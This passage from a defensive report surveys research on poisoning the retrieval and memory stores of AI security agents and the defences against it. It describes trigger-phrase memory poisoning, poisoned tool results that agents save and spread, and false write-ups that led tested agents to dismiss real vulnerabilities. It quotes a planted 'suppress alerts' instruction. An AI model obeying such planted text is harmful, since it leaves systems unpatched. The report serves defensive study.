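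*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to agents that act, testing a driving agent, a question-answering agent and one that handles health records. Each agent searched a memory of past examples to decide what to do. The agents retrieved the planted examples only when the user's request contained a particular phrase. Otherwise they behaved normally, and their performance dropped by less than 1%. With under 0.1% of the memory poisoned, the agents retrieved the planted examples in 82% of attempts, and the attack achieved its final effect in 63%. The success rate above 80% given in the paper's abstract matches the retrieval figure, not the final one.

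AgentPoison assumes the attacker has more access than PoisonedRAG does. The attacker can write to part of the agent's memory and knows the embedding model, although Chen and colleagues found that the trigger phrase also worked with other embedding models. The phrase must also appear in the request. An analyst is unlikely to type it, but a system that builds queries automatically from incoming alerts or bug reports might include text written by an outsider. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) has since extended retrieval attacks to systems that write code. It poisons the examples a model retrieves while programming, which is a risk for agents that write patches.

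### When the agent saves the poison itself

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without having access to it if the agent itself saves the poisoned text. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after an agent reads a single poisoned document or message. The agents did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in sequences of up to 60 sessions, using one of five memory systems. The researchers added the poisoned text once, to the result of one tool call, and then let the agent continue its ordinary work.

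The table covers runs of GPT-5.6-Luna in which all tasks came from one field. In each cell, the first percentage is for a simple poisoned text and the second is for one that another model refined through trial and error.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the poison | Share of those in which it followed the poison | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 90 → 93 | 23 → 47 | 21 → 44 |
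| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 33 → 31 | 23 → 30 | 8 → 9 |
| Letta (layered memory) | 65 → 72 | 24 → 64 | 15 → 46 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 57 → 72 | 14 → 29 | 8 → 21 |
| Memora (facts linked to full episodes) | 86 → 93 | 24 → 32 | 20 → 30 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Graphiti did best because its search seldom returned the poisoned text. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that left it out. Refining the text mostly increased how often the agent followed it, so a builder who measures only retrieval would underestimate a determined attacker.

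The poison also spread, because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, which becomes a second source of the poison. With the refined texts, 37% to 63% of the tasks in which an agent retrieved the poison involved a later copy, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original note would therefore leave much of the problem in place. The same kind of spread occurred without an attacker in the earlier gix-date example, where one agent saved a failed lookup and another repeated it.

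The attack was weaker when the memory already held other material. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed the four fields of work, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. A low rate per task can still add up over a sequence, and with Memora, 45% of the sequences contained at least one affected task. In a vulnerability memory, other records may protect less than their number suggests, because a search for one CVE identifier matches few of them.

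These were not security tasks, but companies already try to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reviewed web links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that told an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. Websites hid the prompts behind buttons for summarising a page. The companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts, and says their success varied between assistants and over time. If the security vendor's attempt succeeded, an analyst's assistant might prefer that vendor's account of a flaw to the supplier's, even though nobody chose that ranking.

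### A defensive system with altered descriptions

*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) describes an attack on a system that protects small networked devices. A conventional classifier identifies the type of attack in the network traffic. The system then retrieves descriptions of the attack type and the device, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking explains the traffic and recommends countermeasures.

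The researchers swapped individual words in the stored descriptions for near-synonyms. Five substitutions in the description of port scanning were enough to make a separate test model mistake it for a different attack. ChatGPT-5 Thinking still recognised the main signs of port scanning but no longer suggested a tool made specifically to detect it.

Across all attack types, the scores that the researchers themselves gave the answers fell from about 9.7 out of 10 to 8.7 on one dataset and 8.4 on the other. The eight models that served as judges recorded smaller drops. The effect is modest, given that the attacker could overwrite the store. The prompt always included the correct name of the attack, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking had presumably learned a great deal about port scanning in training, so a slightly distorted description did little harm.

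### *Poisoned Playbooks*

The model has no such background on a newly published flaw. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested whether a single false write-up could change what a security agent does. The agent had to work out how to exploit a vulnerability and could search 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and by embedding. For each target, the researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes preparing one write-up based on a false claim.

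Eleven of the targets were capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice programs with a deliberate flaw. They came from Dreamhack, a site whose challenges people discuss mostly in Korean, so few English texts compete with a false one. The other eleven were real CVEs, including React2Shell. The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and Park and colleagues repeated some of the challenges with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

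In some runs, the researchers put the false article directly into the model's input alongside the challenge's files. In others, the agent could use its tools and had to find the article by searching. They counted a claim as adopted only if the agent's plan depended on something unique to the false article, not if the agent merely repeated the claim.

When the false article had no competing article, every agent in the comparison of model families adopted it in every challenge tested, five for Claude and nine each for GPT-5.3 and Gemini. As a result, the agent dismissed a real vulnerability in four of the nine challenges, pursued a nonexistent route in three, and applied a flawed method to the right idea in two.

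The attacks seldom failed at retrieval. In the successful runs with a full search, the false article ranked at or near the top of the results. When an attack failed, the agent had often read the article and rejected it because other information in its input contradicted it.

The real CVEs produced a sharp division. These runs used only Opus 4.6:

| Group | Products | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented before the model's cutoff | Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | Rejected in all three |
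| Published after the cutoff | React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | Adopted in all seven |
| Published after the cutoff, in a component the model knew well | Redis | Rejected, though an earlier model had adopted it |

Severity does not explain the difference, because ten of the eleven flaws scored 9.8 or higher. The false claims were also similar. Judging by the short labels Park and colleagues give them, each described a protection that did not exist or did not stop the attack. For React2Shell, the supposed protection was a check in Next.js. A defender who believed such a claim would conclude that an unpatched server was safe.

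### Three kinds of claim

Park and colleagues explain the results by asking what evidence the agent could have used to refute each claim. They distinguish the material in front of the agent, such as source code and settings, from what the model learned in training.

| Kind of claim | What could refute it | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Code or settings that the agent already has | A function in the program removes dangerous input | Rejected |
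| Knowledge-verifiable | The model's training | Redis has a safeguard that stops the attack | Depends on the model |
| Runtime-dependent | Evidence the agent lacks, such as how the exact version behaves when it runs | Next.js blocks the React2Shell request | Adopted |

This explains the Redis result. The newer model cited specific knowledge of how Redis restricts its scripts, which the earlier one evidently lacked. Better models should therefore reject more false claims about familiar software, but they won't have evidence about a component that changed after their training ended unless they look for it.

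The classification depends on both the claim and the agent's situation. One challenge involved a false statement about how SQLite writes its log. Park and colleagues list it as runtime-dependent, and agents from all three model families adopted it when there were no competing articles. In a run with full access to the challenge, the agent rejected the statement after finding code that contradicted it. A builder therefore cannot classify claims permanently, but may be able to make a claim checkable by giving the agent more to read.

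The term "runtime-dependent" also makes some of these claims sound harder to check than they were. None of the agents tried to inspect the exact version of a component or to run it. Four of the seven adopted claims concerned Next.js, n8n, OpenSSL and Tika, whose source code is public, so an agent with internet access could have looked for the supposed protection. This is the same kind of work as the code step in the admission check for SQLite. SharePoint, WSUS and Oracle's software are closed source, so a company would need a test installation or a statement from the supplier.

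### What two simple defences achieved

As a first defence, Park and colleagues instructed the agent to separate claims it could verify using the available material from those it could not, and to avoid treating the unverified ones as fact. They tested this on five challenges with false claims about the behaviour of SQLite, a system library, a Redis client, a template engine and the Chrome browser. The instruction reduced the agent's adoption of the false claims from 100% in all five challenges to zero in four and about zero in the fifth.

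This is a large effect for a few sentences in a prompt, but all five challenges came with source code, so the agent could work from the code once it had set the false claim aside. Park and colleagues report no such test on the seven real CVEs, where the agent had little other evidence. The instruction might lead the agent to say "unverified" instead of "protected" in those cases, which would be an improvement, but the agent still would not know whether the server was safe.

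The other defence was to retrieve several sources and compare them. Park and colleagues say this reduced adoption substantially when the store contained correct documents on the same subject, but they give no figures. It fails when no correct document exists. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) found the same limit when they tested credibility scores. One question retrieved only poisoned documents, and the system gave no answer.

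Using several sources also helps only if they are independent. An attacker could publish the same claim in several places, which Park and colleagues anticipate but did not test. A system that counts matching documents would need to trace them to their origins first. The same applies to CISA's duplicated score for a fabricated SQLite record.

### How far the results carry over

The study tested only eleven real CVEs, so its evidence that the two groups differ is stronger than its estimate of either group's success rate. If false claims were equally likely to succeed against old and new CVEs, a split as uneven as zero of three and seven of eight would occur only about 2% of the time. But seven of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. The paper also does not report how many runs produced each 0% or 100% result, and a model may respond differently on another attempt.

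For the newer CVEs, the researchers deliberately chose false claims that the CVE description could neither confirm nor refute. A capable attacker could do the same, so the result is a fair warning. But it is a poor estimate of how often an agent would accept an ordinary error, such as a wrong function name that it could look up.

The explanation has less support than the result itself. Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real CVEs partly according to whether the agent adopted the claim, so it is partly circular to say that agents adopt runtime-dependent claims. The distinction is still plausible because it also fits the challenges in which code contradicted the article. A proper test would have two people classify new claims before any agent sees them, then compare the agents' responses with what those classifications predict.

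In some runs, the researchers removed correct write-ups from the store so that the false one would not have to compete with them. That is unrealistic for Log4j, which has years of documentation, but fairly realistic for the first hours after a vulnerability is disclosed. Bogus exploits for React2Shell were already circulating at that stage. But React had published its advisory alongside the CVE record, and CISA confirmed attacks two days later. A vulnerability memory containing the advisory and CISA's confirmation would have given the model grounds to doubt a claim that Next.js users were protected. How much the model would have relied on these sources is unknown, since the study reports no run that combined them with a false write-up.

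The tested models are no longer the newest, and a current one was probably trained on text about React2Shell. It might therefore reject the false claim for the same reason that Opus 4.6 rejected those about Log4j. But that training would not help it reject false claims about a flaw published last week, and a vulnerability memory exists to cover such recent flaws.

The largest gap between the study and most companies' needs is that the study's agents were trying to exploit a flaw, while most companies would use a vulnerability memory to decide what to patch. An attacking agent that follows a bad lead can notice that its exploit fails and try something else. A triage agent that accepts a false assurance closes the ticket and gets no such feedback, so it may stay misled for longer. But a defender has resources that the attacking agents lacked, including the supplier's advisory, the KEV catalog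 and the option of patching without settling whether the assurance is true.

Ikbarieh and colleagues did test a defensive system and found only a small effect, but their altered texts described familiar attacks and made no outright false claim about a new flaw. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, and neither measures how a triage agent handles a false assurance about a new CVE. A company can measure this in a separate copy of its store. It could take recent CVEs that affect its software, add one document to each that wrongly says the product is protected, and count how often the agent lowers the patch's priority, with and without the supplier's advisory in its input.

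## Protecting the memory and limiting the damage of a bad record

A company can stop a bad record at four points: when it enters the store, when a search returns it, when someone is about to act on it, and after someone discovers the error. Most published defences work at the second point. *DenialRAG* (2026), for example, tests five defences, all on a store that already contains the poisoned text. The builder of a vulnerability memory can do more at entry than the operator of a system that searches the open web, because the builder chooses the sources.

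### At entry

One record mixes statements from several organisations, so the store should save who made the statement in each field, where and when, and which earlier statement it depends on, if the builder can tell. In the false SQLite record CVE-2026-51302, the description came from MITRE and the score of 9.8 came from CISA, which had only MITRE's description and its references to work from. With that dependency saved, a later check for independent support would count one source for the record instead of two.

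An allowlist names the sources that may write to the store, and it works best when it sets permissions for each field. CISA's catalog may set the exploitation status, and the supplier may set the fixed versions. Blog posts and linked pages may not set any field and go into a separate collection. Listing a whole website is too broad when anyone can open an account there, as programmervuln did on GitHub, so the list should name React's own repository rather than all of GitHub.

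An attacker who knows which sources are on the list will use one of them. The fabricated SQLite records came through MITRE, which no builder could sensibly leave out. The admission check catches some of those records, and a quarantine does the same for other text. It keeps a new claim out of ordinary searches until the supplier confirms it or a second source supports it with independent evidence, such as a test. Another article repeating the claim does not count as support, and neither does the passing of time, since perhaps nobody has checked the claim.

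Quarantine delays information, so it should be stricter for reassuring claims than for warnings. A post reporting attacks on a new flaw can go to an analyst immediately with the label "unconfirmed", but a claim that a default setting blocks the attack should stay in quarantine until it is confirmed.

The system also has to treat the text of a record as data, not as instructions. The simplest method is to put the text in a marked field and tell the model never to follow instructions inside it. This helps, but the model may still follow them. A stronger method uses two models. The first has no tools, and it reads the advisory and fills in a form with fixed fields. Ordinary code then checks that the version is in a valid format and that the product exists. The second model has tools but sees only the form. This stops hidden instructions, because they would have to fit into a field such as the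 version number, but a false version number can still pass the checks.

Filtering text by its appearance is much weaker than filtering it by origin, because evading a rule about origin requires gaining control of a listed source. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system with an entry check, a re-ranking step and a consensus check, which together cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. But an attacker who changed the documents' formatting and left the false text intact got all 500 test documents past the entry check.

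### Answering from each document separately

If a planted text gets in anyway, the system can limit its influence on the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a method called RobustRAG:

1. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage. It replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
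2. Code extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. Code discards every keyword whose count falls below a threshold.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

A planted passage can add only one to the count of any keyword, however often it repeats the word, so it is possible to work out every answer an attacker could cause. Xiang and colleagues proved that, with one planted passage among ten, the answers to 38% of the questions in one dataset would stay correct whatever that passage contained, even if the attacker knew the method. The method reduced the success rates of two actual attacks on the same dataset and model from 66% and 80% to 15%. Accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval.

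RobustRAG relies on useful genuine passages outnumbering planted ones, so an obvious attack is to plant more. Its provable protection fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted. The default test for *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method with its own proof, also keeps planted texts in the minority, at one in eight.

The assumption fails for new vulnerabilities even if the attacker does nothing extra. The threshold in these tests was the smaller of 3 and 0.2 × *n*, where *n* is the number of passages that gave an answer. A keyword therefore needs a count of 2 when ten passages answer. If only three answer, which is realistic for a newly published CVE, the threshold is 0.6, and a planted version number needs only one mention to survive. A builder could require two mentions, but that would also remove a correct version number that appears only in the supplier's advisory.

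Voting also favours stale facts in a vulnerability memory. If a vendor corrects the fixed version from 4.2 to 4.3 but seven older articles in the search results still give 4.2, RobustRAG discards the correction and keeps the outdated version, because the correction appears only once and the threshold for eight answers is 1.6. The order of precedence among sources should determine the official fields, and voting should apply only to the accompanying write-ups.

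*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) partly does this by taking a document's rank or reliability into account when it removes contradictory documents. Attacks written to pass its contradiction check got through more often than ordinary ones but did less harm, presumably because a text that avoids contradicting the others can't contain much false information. The check may offer less protection on the first day of a vulnerability, when there may be few other documents to contradict.

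### Filtering clusters of similar texts

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that an attacker who plants several texts for one question usually generates them in the same way, so their embeddings lie close together. It splits the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes the suspiciously tight one. It also measures how many words the texts share, to avoid discarding genuine documents clustered with a single planted one. The model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining texts and answers from whichever it rates as more reliable.

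The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer on a standard set of general questions, as a percentage.

| Defence | 20% of retrieved texts planted | 60% planted | 100% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 97 | 98 |
| RobustRAG | 27 | 63 | 83 |
| TrustRAG, cluster filter only | 50 | 3 | 6 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The filter alone does little against one planted text, since one text cannot form a cluster. In the last column, where every text is planted, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, and those answers can only have come from what the model learned in training. The model got 70% right with no documents.

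A model has no such knowledge of last week's CVE. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions the model could rarely answer without retrieval (3% correct). With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved texts, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. On more familiar questions, it removed 13%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. TrustRAG's second stage is therefore a poor choice for a store meant to supply what the model doesn't know.

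The cluster filter has trouble with vulnerability data because the NVD, CIRCL and OpenCVE all hold nearly the same description of a flaw. The genuine texts therefore form the tight cluster, and the false write-up falls outside it. *GuardRAG* (2026), another cluster filter, lists two main limitations. It can wrongly remove genuine texts that resemble each other, and it detects planted texts poorly when few of them are retrieved. Grouping copies by CVE identifier and origin before clustering would remove most of the false matches.

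An attacker who knows about the filter can try to evade it by planting a single text or varying the wording. In Zhou, Lee and colleagues' own test of TrustRAG, the attack with varied wording succeeded for only 1% to 9% of questions. The CamoDocs attack, which camouflages its texts, succeeded for 23% and 29%. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents RAGDefender, a newer filter that beat RobustRAG in every setting tested and remained effective against synonyms and paraphrases, though it still has to identify planted texts from their content.

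### Ranking by the credibility of the source

AuthRank, by Jia and colleagues, looks at where a text comes from and who builds on it. It adapts PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

Threat reports rarely cite each other formally, so AuthRank infers the citations. A language model compares each pair of documents with fairly similar embeddings and scores, from 0 to 1, how far the newer one continues the discussion in the older one. That score becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older. A document that contradicts an earlier one should get little or no link to it, whereas a formal citation would add to the earlier document's authority even if the newer document refuted it. But the model sometimes linked genuine documents to planted ones, because the planted ones also contained true statements.

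The score of document *i* is then:

score(i) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ [ w(j,i) / W(j) ] × score(j)

The sum runs over every document *j* that links to *i*. Here w(j,i) is the weight of that link, W(j) is the total weight of all links from *j*, *n* is the number of documents, and β is 0.85. Each document starts with a small equal share and passes 85% of its score to the documents it builds on.

A store might hold four documents: a security company's report, two later articles that build only on that report, and a planted post that no other document builds on. The post and the two articles each score 0.15/4, or 0.0375. The report scores 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375), or about 0.101, which is 2.7 times the post's score.

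Older documents have had longer to collect links, so AuthRank reduces their scores after a grace period *r*:

factor = 1 if age ≤ r, otherwise the larger of 0 and 1 − λ × (age − r)

Jia and colleagues measure age in months and set the rate λ to 0.01. If the report is 30 months old and the builder allows a grace period of 12 months, the factor is 1 − 0.01 × 18, or 0.82, and the report's score falls from 0.101 to 0.083. This decay is reasonable for news about attackers but risky for official records. A supplier's advisory from nine years ago would keep only 4% of its score, even though the fixed version it lists may still be correct and attackers still try to exploit flaws of that age. A builder should exempt such records from the decay.

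AuthRank also averages the reduced scores of an author's earlier documents and adds the result to the new document's score, so a new report from an established team gets credit for the team's earlier work. It then rescales the totals to between 0 and 1. For each question, the system retrieves twice as many documents as it needs by similarity, keeps the half with the highest AuthRank scores, and shows the model those scores.

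On a standard question set with one to five planted documents per question, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The set has no authors or dates, so the gain comes from the links alone. The second test used about 300 excerpts from threat reports, news and Wikipedia, with ten planted passages for each of five queries about known attacker groups.

| Query | Correct answer | Planted answer | Score of top genuine source | Score of top planted source | Result |
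|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's affiliation | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What kind of organisation Fancy Bear is | State-sponsored | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus Group's targets | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open source | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | Crime | Testing companies' security for them | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
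| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | A criminal group | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

For the fourth query, the initial similarity search returned only planted passages, so re-ranking had nothing better to promote. The model declined to answer because every source had a low score. Declining was the right response, but the attacker still kept the analyst from getting a correct answer that was in the store.

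Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the five queries are only an illustration. The queries also concern famous groups, and a model probably learned from its training data that Cozy Bear is Russian. It is hard to tell how much AuthRank contributed without running the same queries with the scores removed.

The other case is closer to the work of a vulnerability memory. An attacker sets up a web domain for a malware campaign and, before the campaign starts, publishes a blog post that describes the domain as harmless and advises readers to "suppress alerts for this domain". The post is worded like an ordinary security advisory, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably pass it. Without AuthRank, the model labelled the domain benign. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05, and the model answered that it didn't know.

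Credibility scores are least reliable for new threats because links take time to accumulate. When React published its React2Shell advisory, no other article had built on it yet, so its score would have depended entirely on React's existing reputation. A genuine discovery by an unknown researcher would have scored no better than the attacker's blog post. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses a genuine first report. A vulnerability memory can avoid part of the problem by giving each supplier's advisories a fixed high score when they concern that supplier's own products.

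An attacker who knows about the scores can also manipulate them. In the example with four documents, suppose the attacker adds two posts that build on the planted one. The planted post and the genuine report now both score 0.0675. If the report is 30 months old, decay reduces its score to 0.055, and the planted post ranks first. Jia and colleagues propose assigning initial authority to a small set of verified authors, which would make this manipulation much harder.

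Combining these methods helps only if they depend on different evidence. In TriShieldRAG, the same poisoned text could mislead both the re-ranking and the consensus check. Park and colleagues' comparison of several sources has the same limit, since it fails when no source in the store is correct.

### What a mistake costs

Some bad records will get through, so the system should require more evidence for actions that would do more harm if the record were wrong. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much more evidence is needed.

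A new CVE affects a company's web server, and the next scheduled update is a month away. Patching now costs $2,000 in staff time and interruption. A break-in would cost $500,000. If an attack on this server is possible, there is a 5% chance that someone will carry it out within the month.

| Decision | Server is exploitable | Server is not exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Patch now | $2,000 | $2,000 |
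| Wait a month | $25,000 on average (5% of $500,000) | $0 |

If *q* is the probability that the server is exploitable, waiting costs $25,000 × *q* on average, which is $2,000 when *q* is 8%. The company should therefore patch on a warning that it considers only 10% likely to be right. After a claim that the server is safe, it should wait only if it is at least 92% sure the claim is right.

Suppose the company initially thinks the server is 70% likely to be exploitable. To go from 30% to 92% confidence that it is safe, the company needs evidence that is about 27 times as likely to appear if the server is safe as if it is exploitable. An anonymous write-up is much weaker evidence than that, since an attacker can publish "Next.js blocks this request" whether or not it is true. Even a failed exploit may be worthless as evidence, because the exploit itself may be bogus, as some for React2Shell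 were.

"Not exploitable" is also harder to prove than "exploitable". One working attack proves that a server is vulnerable, but proving it safe means ruling out every route of attack, including those that depend on settings the analyst hasn't seen.

The 8% break-even point depends on the assumed figures. Patching capacity is scarce. Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 report, says organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. A flood of invented flaws does damage by using up this capacity and delaying necessary patches. If that delay raises the cost of a needless patch to $10,000, the break-even point rises to 40%.

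More drastic actions need even better evidence. If taking the server offline until a patch is ready costs $100,000, it isn't worth doing even if the server is certainly exploitable, because the expected loss is only $25,000. If confirmed attacks raise the chance of a break-in to 40%, the expected loss rises to $200,000, and taking it offline makes sense once *q* passes 50%.

A builder can turn this into rules that ordinary code enforces, whatever the model concludes:

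| Action | Harm if the record is wrong | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Warn an analyst or open a ticket | A few minutes of work | Any record that is not on hold |
| Patch a test system | A few hours of work | A record from an allowed source |
| Patch a production system | A short interruption | A fixed version confirmed by the supplier, and passing tests |
| Take a service offline | The outage an attacker may have wanted | Confirmed attacks, and a person's approval |
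| Postpone a patch as "not exploitable" | An unnoticed break-in | The supplier's statement or a valid test on the exact version, with an expiry date |
| Suppress future alerts | Many unnoticed break-ins | A person's decision, never a retrieved text |

An attacker who knows these rules will try to trigger many minor actions instead of one major one. Limiting how many tickets one original source can cause in a day would help. With a limit of five, the 55 SQLite advisories from one account would have produced five tickets and a request for someone to look at the account.

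### How this fits CISA's SSVC

Security teams already have a method for matching responses to evidence, a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. SSVC replaces a numerical score with a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to a decision.

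In the version that CISA (2022) published, the questions cover exploitation, automation, technical impact, how much essential work depends on the product, and how far a compromise could harm people. The last two combine into one rating. There are four decisions. "Track" and "Track*" mean patching on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for the second. "Attend" means patching sooner and "Act" as soon as possible. For a flaw that attackers can automate and that gives them total control, the tree works out as follows:

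| Exploitation | Low effect on work and people | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public exploit code | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active attacks | Attend | Act | Act |

CISA marked the fabricated CVE-2026-51302 as automatable, with total impact and public exploit code. The record could therefore have reached "Attend" but not "Act", which requires reliable evidence of attacks from a credible source. For raising a record's priority, the tree is already consistent with the recommendation in the cost example.

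CISA's stricter directive of June 2026 uses four yes-or-no questions to set deadlines. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw on an internet-facing server if exploitation can be automated and gives the attacker total control, even if the flaw isn't in the KEV catalog. If counted from publication, that deadline would have passed almost a day before MITRE rejected the SQLite record, and an agency would have had no patch to install because there was no flaw.

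False reassurance can do more harm. The next table changes the answers for a real flaw of this kind, using the combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, maintains SSVC.

| Wrong answer | Deadline if the flaw is not in the KEV catalog | Deadline if it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |
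| "Attackers cannot automate this" | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check |
| "They gain only partial control" | 14 days | 3 days |
| "The server does not face the internet" | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check |
| All three | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

Before a flaw enters the KEV catalog, one false sentence in a write-up can add 11 days to the deadline. Once the flaw is listed, no single wrong answer about it or the server changes the deadline. The company should therefore be strictest about who may fill in these fields before the flaw is listed. It should take the answer about internet exposure from its own inventory, where no outside text can change it.

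CISA's assessments cover 45.8% of CVE records, according to VulnCheck, which sells a competing feed. For the rest, a company may ask its model to judge from whatever text it can find whether an attack can be automated and what its impact would be, so a false write-up can easily influence the model's judgment.

SSVC has no "unknown" answer. CERT/CC's *Likely Decision Points and Relevant Data* explains that such an option lets people build assumptions into the tree without stating them. It recommends that analysts choose the most reasonable assumption and support it with evidence from past cases. The store can still keep "unknown", because it holds what the sources have established, and the system adds a visible assumption only when it has to decide. CERT/CC also marks every vendor "Unknown" by default, so that a vendor that has made no statement is not assumed to be "not affected".

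The cost example suggests assuming the worse answer when a field is empty, and the resulting workload may be manageable. Bitsight's *Do We Need Yet Another Vulnerability Scoring System?* analyzed CISA's data on the assumption that every affected system was critical to its owner, and still put only 0.52% of the flaws in "Act" and 21.9% in "Attend". Those figures are from 2024. A fifth of November's 574 new records a day would be about 115, before the company removes records for products it doesn't use.

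"No evidence of exploitation" is the weakest answer in the decision tree because it can be given without any evidence. CISA's guide advises attaching a time to it.

### Tracing what depended on a bad record

When MITRE rejected the SQLite records, a company with a good import job would have marked them as rejected within the hour. That would correct future answers, but not the answers, tickets and changes based on those records over the previous four days.

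To find them, the system needs a log made at the time. Each answer should list the identifier and version of every passage in the model's input. Each ticket should name the answer behind it, each change to a system should name its ticket, and each agent note should name its sources. A search can then run forward from the rejected record. For an invented company, it might return this:

| What depended on CVE-2026-51302 | What to do |
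|---|---|
| A web service that an agent took offline | Have a person check it and bring it back first |
| A genuine patch that the team postponed to deal with SQLite | Put it back at the top of the queue |
| An open ticket to replace SQLite on 40 servers | Close it, unless another flaw requires the same work |
| A completed upgrade to a newer SQLite release | Keep it |
| An agent's note that SQLite 3.41 is critically vulnerable | Invalidate it, along with any notes based on it |
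| A report sent to a customer | Send a correction |

The postponed patch is easy to miss because it never mentioned SQLite. To find such cases, the log has to include the whole ranking, so that someone can recompute it without the false record and see which items move up. Rolling back also doesn't always mean restoring the earlier state. The reason given for the upgrade was false, but the newer release fixes real bugs, and reinstalling the old one would bring them back.

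If the bad record gave false reassurance, the company should instead begin by restoring any suppressed alerts, reopening the tickets it closed and patching the servers. It should then check whether anyone broke in while it relied on the record.

A bad record in the model's input may not have affected the answer. When a search returns hundreds of answers, the system can ask each question again without the bad record and put the answers that change at the top of the list. Since a model's answers vary, it should ask each question a few times with the record and a few times without it. Researchers are working on more exact methods. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) cites a study, *Who Taught the Lie?*, on tracing wrong answers to the poisoned texts that caused them.

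Following the links in a log will not find every copy of a bad record. In the MemoryDojo experiments, agents often retrieved later copies of a planted instruction instead of the original. After following the links, the system should also search notes, summaries and tickets for the CVE identifier and distinctive phrases from the record.

Restoring a week-old backup would remove the bad record, but at November's rate of 574 records a day, it would also remove about 4,000 good ones, plus every correction made since the backup. With the two-date design, the company can instead withdraw only what came from one source after a certain date, then rebuild the summaries and embeddings that used it.

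### Rehearsing with planted test records

A log that nobody has used to trace a bad record may lack a link needed to do so. A company can test its log by planting false records in a separate copy of the whole system, including the ticket queue and a few servers that no customer uses. It should never submit these records to a public database or post them online, because other companies' systems would import them.

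1. Write about twenty records for products in the test inventory. Half should raise a false alarm and half should say falsely that a flaw is harmless. Give each an internal identifier and a unique phrase to search for later.
2. Add ten genuine, urgent records as a control. A defence that holds all thirty has not shown that it can recognise false ones.
3. Send the records through the normal import routes, without telling the people who review held records.
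4. Let the agents work for several days, and have a separate observer list everything that the false records affect.
5. Mark the false records as rejected and start the clock.
6. Ask the team to trace and reverse the effects, then compare its list with the observer's.

The team should note whether each false record was caught at entry, at retrieval, at the point of action or not at all. If entry checks caught none but the rules on actions caught all twenty, the company is relying on one layer of protection. The team should also measure how long each genuine record was delayed, because a two-day delay would have been too long for React2Shell.

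Two useful measures of recovery are the share of affected items that the team found and the time it took to reverse them. If the observer listed 40 items and the team found 34, the team can trace the six it missed to see which links the log lacks. A likely cause of such a gap is an agent's note without sources.

Twenty false records are too few to prove that a system is safe. Even if none of them caused a harmful action, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Repeating the drill with new records each quarter, and after any change of model, narrows that range and catches defences that have stopped working. After each drill, a search for the unique phrases will show whether anything from the test has reached the real store.
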